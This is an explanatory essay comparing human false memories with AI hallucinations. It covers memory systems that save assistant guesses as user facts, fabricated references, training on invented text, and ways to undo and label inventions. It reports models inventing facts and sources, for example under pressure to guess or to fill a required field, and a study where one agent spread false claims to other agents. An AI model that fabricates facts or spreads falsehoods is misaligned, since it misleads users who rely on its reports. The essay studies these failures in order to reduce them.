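MemOS saved the most true facts and the most falsehoods. Memobase left out four fifths of the falsehoods, but mainly because it saved little overall. None of these systems was good at distinguishing what the user had said from what the assistant had assumed. Some of the researchers helped develop MemOS, which is a reason for caution about its lead on true facts, although they also found it worst at leaving out falsehoods.

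The last two columns matter for correcting an invention. When a user says something has changed, the system should replace the old entry, but most of the systems usually failed to. Chen and colleagues attribute many of these failures to the system never having saved the original fact, so a missed change doesn't always leave a false entry behind.

Unsupported claims also persist in medical conversations, even without a separate memory system. *MedBench v5* (2026) found that once such a claim had entered a case, models tended to keep it from turn to turn and use it in their diagnosis. Withholding or delaying evidence barely changed how often models first made these claims, but it made the models worse at dropping them later.

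An invention is harder to remove when several agents share their work. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), agents had private memories and could search a shared web that other agents contributed to. One agent spread false claims, and in the worst case the others accepted 96% of them. Some of these false beliefs survived after that agent left, because its claims remained in the others' memories and on the web.

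Each handover can also make an invention harder to recognise. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed inventions through four stages, from a single checkable fact to a conclusion in an edited text. GPT-4o's ability to detect them fell by 21.1 percentage points across the stages. An invented appointment date is easy to look up, but a sentence about the keeper's "long experience" may depend on that date without mentioning it.

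### Training on text that contains inventions

If a developer trains a model on text that earlier models wrote, the new model might learn a falsehood they invented, or a general habit of stating things it doesn't know. A learned falsehood would be the closest equivalent of a witness's false memory, since the model could repeat it without having it in its context.

The evidence for the habit is stronger. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), whose work Chakrabarti summarises, found that further training on facts a model did not know encouraged hallucination. In Lin and colleagues' experiment with biographies, training a model on text more accurate than its own still made it less accurate. Training text therefore doesn't have to be false to have this effect. Text full of inventions should carry at least the same risk, since no model can have learned the invented facts from other sources, but this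 is an inference because the experiments did not set out to test false text.

There is less evidence that models learn individual fake references. Topaz and colleagues had earlier audited 2.5 million biomedical papers and flagged thousands of suspected fabrications, including 18 of the 30 references in one paper on urinary surgery. In their later test of missing references, 50 of the 69 passages came from places where a fabricated reference had appeared in print. The models' answers rarely resembled the published fabrications, and when the models fabricated, they generally invented new references. The average similarity between titles was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, and almost none of the identifiers matched.

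This is only partly reassuring. Some of the papers may have appeared after the developers collected the models' training text, too late for the models to learn from them. A reference that appears once is also hard for a model to memorise, whether it is real or fake, but a fake that many authors copied from one another would be easier to learn. A model that searches the web can also find a fake in a published paper and cite it as though someone had checked it, even if it never learned the fake in training.

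### Witnesses and models compared

The parallel between people and models is strongest for pressure at questioning, because experiments with both have varied the pressure and counted the inventions. Witnesses who may say "don't know" invent fewer answers than those who must answer every question, and GPT-5 mini gave far more wrong answers when told to guess. The later effects are less clear. People are less likely to repeat an invention they were forced to make than one they volunteered, but nobody seems to have made the same comparison for models. A test could force a model to name a source in one conversation, let it volunteer one in another, and count how often it repeats each source later.

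**Confirmation by the questioner.** An interviewer who says "That's right" strengthens a witness's false memory. The closest evidence on models comes from *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), which found that seeing their first answer made models more confident in it and more likely to keep it. The models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. A model's visible answer may therefore work a little like an interviewer's approval, and a "That's right" from the user might add to the effect. But the experiment did not test user praise for invented facts, so this is only an analogy.

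**Loss of the source.** A witness may remember the image of the cap but forget having made it up. Within a conversation, a model doesn't lose the source this way, because the text still shows who wrote what. The source also had opposite effects in people and models. Pezdek, Lam and Sperry found that details from other people influenced witnesses more than details the witnesses had made up, while Tsui's models were better at rejecting an error from the user than the same error in their own reply. The two tasks differ, since one measures memory a week later and the other measures immediate correction, but the results don't support the idea that models and people confuse sources in the same way.

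Stored memory is a closer match. When a system saves the assistant's remark about Mark as a fact about the user, the result resembles a witness's source error, and HaluMem shows by experiment that this happens often. But the causes differ, because the witness's memory of the source fades over weeks, while the system may never have recorded the source. Summarising the entry five times might make it less accurate, but storing it for two months would not.

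### Undoing an invention

People can give up a false memory, though some still picture the event after they stop believing it happened. Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Unringing the bell*, interviewed 123 adults about childhood events that a relative had described, and added an invented one about getting lost in a shop at age five. The researchers then told participants the story was false and explained how they had made it up.

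| | Before the explanation | Just after | Three days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered the event | 13.8% | 11% | 6% |
| Remembered it or believed it had happened | 66% | 14% | 12% |

Belief in the event dropped sharply right after the explanation, but memories of it faded more slowly. Of the 13 people who still remembered the event just after the explanation, 9 no longer believed it had happened. Psychologists call such a memory a nonbelieved memory. The psychologist Jean Piaget, for example, kept a vivid image of a childhood kidnapping attempt even after learning that his nanny had invented it.

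The richest memories were the most likely to persist. Everyone received the explanation, so the study had no comparison group, and the last survey offered a "not sure" answer that the interviews did not. Those differences could explain some of the later fall in memories, but they could hardly explain the immediate collapse in belief.

Greene and colleagues describe an earlier study by Oeberst and colleagues, which first reminded people that memories can come from photographs or relatives' stories and explained how memory works. After highly suggestive interviews, this cut false memories from 56% to 23%, but about 60% of participants still accepted that the event had happened. A year later, after a full explanation, about a quarter still remembered or accepted it. Telling people which event was false seems to affect whether they believe it happened.

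Both studies concern childhood events that someone else suggested, so their figures may not apply to answers a witness was forced to invent. Three days is also a short delay. In Chrobak and Zaragoza's experiment, some people rejected the prank they had invented when tested after one week but reported it as real after eight weeks.

A model's invention can be much easier or much harder to undo, depending on where it is. Starting a new conversation removes it completely if no software has saved it, and so does deleting a stored note if that note is the only copy. The deleted note leaves nothing like Piaget's image, although the model may invent the same thing again.

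Deleting a false claim is unreliable because copies of it can remain. In *False Belief Dissemination*, the best countermeasures reduced false belief from 84.4% to 27.8%. Refuting the specific claim and posting corrections on the shared platform worked better than general warnings, much as it helps to tell people exactly which event was false.

Software could instead keep the note and label it as false, much as Piaget kept the image without the belief. A label can warn the model if the same claim turns up on a web page next month, which deletion can't do. But a later summary might keep the claim and drop the label. The comparison with Piaget is only an analogy. A fair test would measure how often models repeat claims that someone has deleted, labelled or left alone.

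An invention is hardest to undo once it is in a model's weights. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody can edit or delete a fact in the weights as they could a stored note. If someone has found the false text, a developer can remove it before training the next model.

### Keeping records that don't turn guesses into facts

A person who forgets where a detail came from may never recover the source, but software can store it from the start. Each saved claim should come with its source and how certain it is. The entries below are invented, and continue the example of the lighthouse keeper:

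| Claim | Source | Certainty | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took up the post in 1873 | Attached document, page 12 | Checked against the page | Long-term memory |
| Trained on the mainland | Model's reading of a hint in a letter | Probable | Working notes, with the quotation |
| Born in 1840 | None | Guess | Working notes, until somebody checks |

Working notes last only as long as the task, so a guess can guide a search without reappearing a month later as a fact. If the search finds the birth date in a parish register, the claim can move to long-term memory with the register as its source. If the user corrects a date, the software should look for everything that relied on the old one, including summaries.

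A compulsory source field could lead a model to invent a source, just as a required field led GPT-5.5 to invent a customer's mood. The field should accept "none", and the software should fill in whatever it can without the model, such as whether a sentence came from the user, the assistant or a document. A model's own confidence rating isn't enough evidence to save a guess as a fact.

The timing of checks matters too. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, checking between stages left the rate of inventions 42.2 percentage points lower than a single check at the end did with the same tools. The best time to check the keeper's date of birth is before it goes into memory, while it is still a single date and the documents are at hand.

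These rules will keep some true facts out of memory, because people often mention things once and never confirm them. For a film preference, it may be better to save the guess and occasionally be wrong than to ask the user to confirm everything, but an allergy or a witness's description of a suspect is worth confirming.
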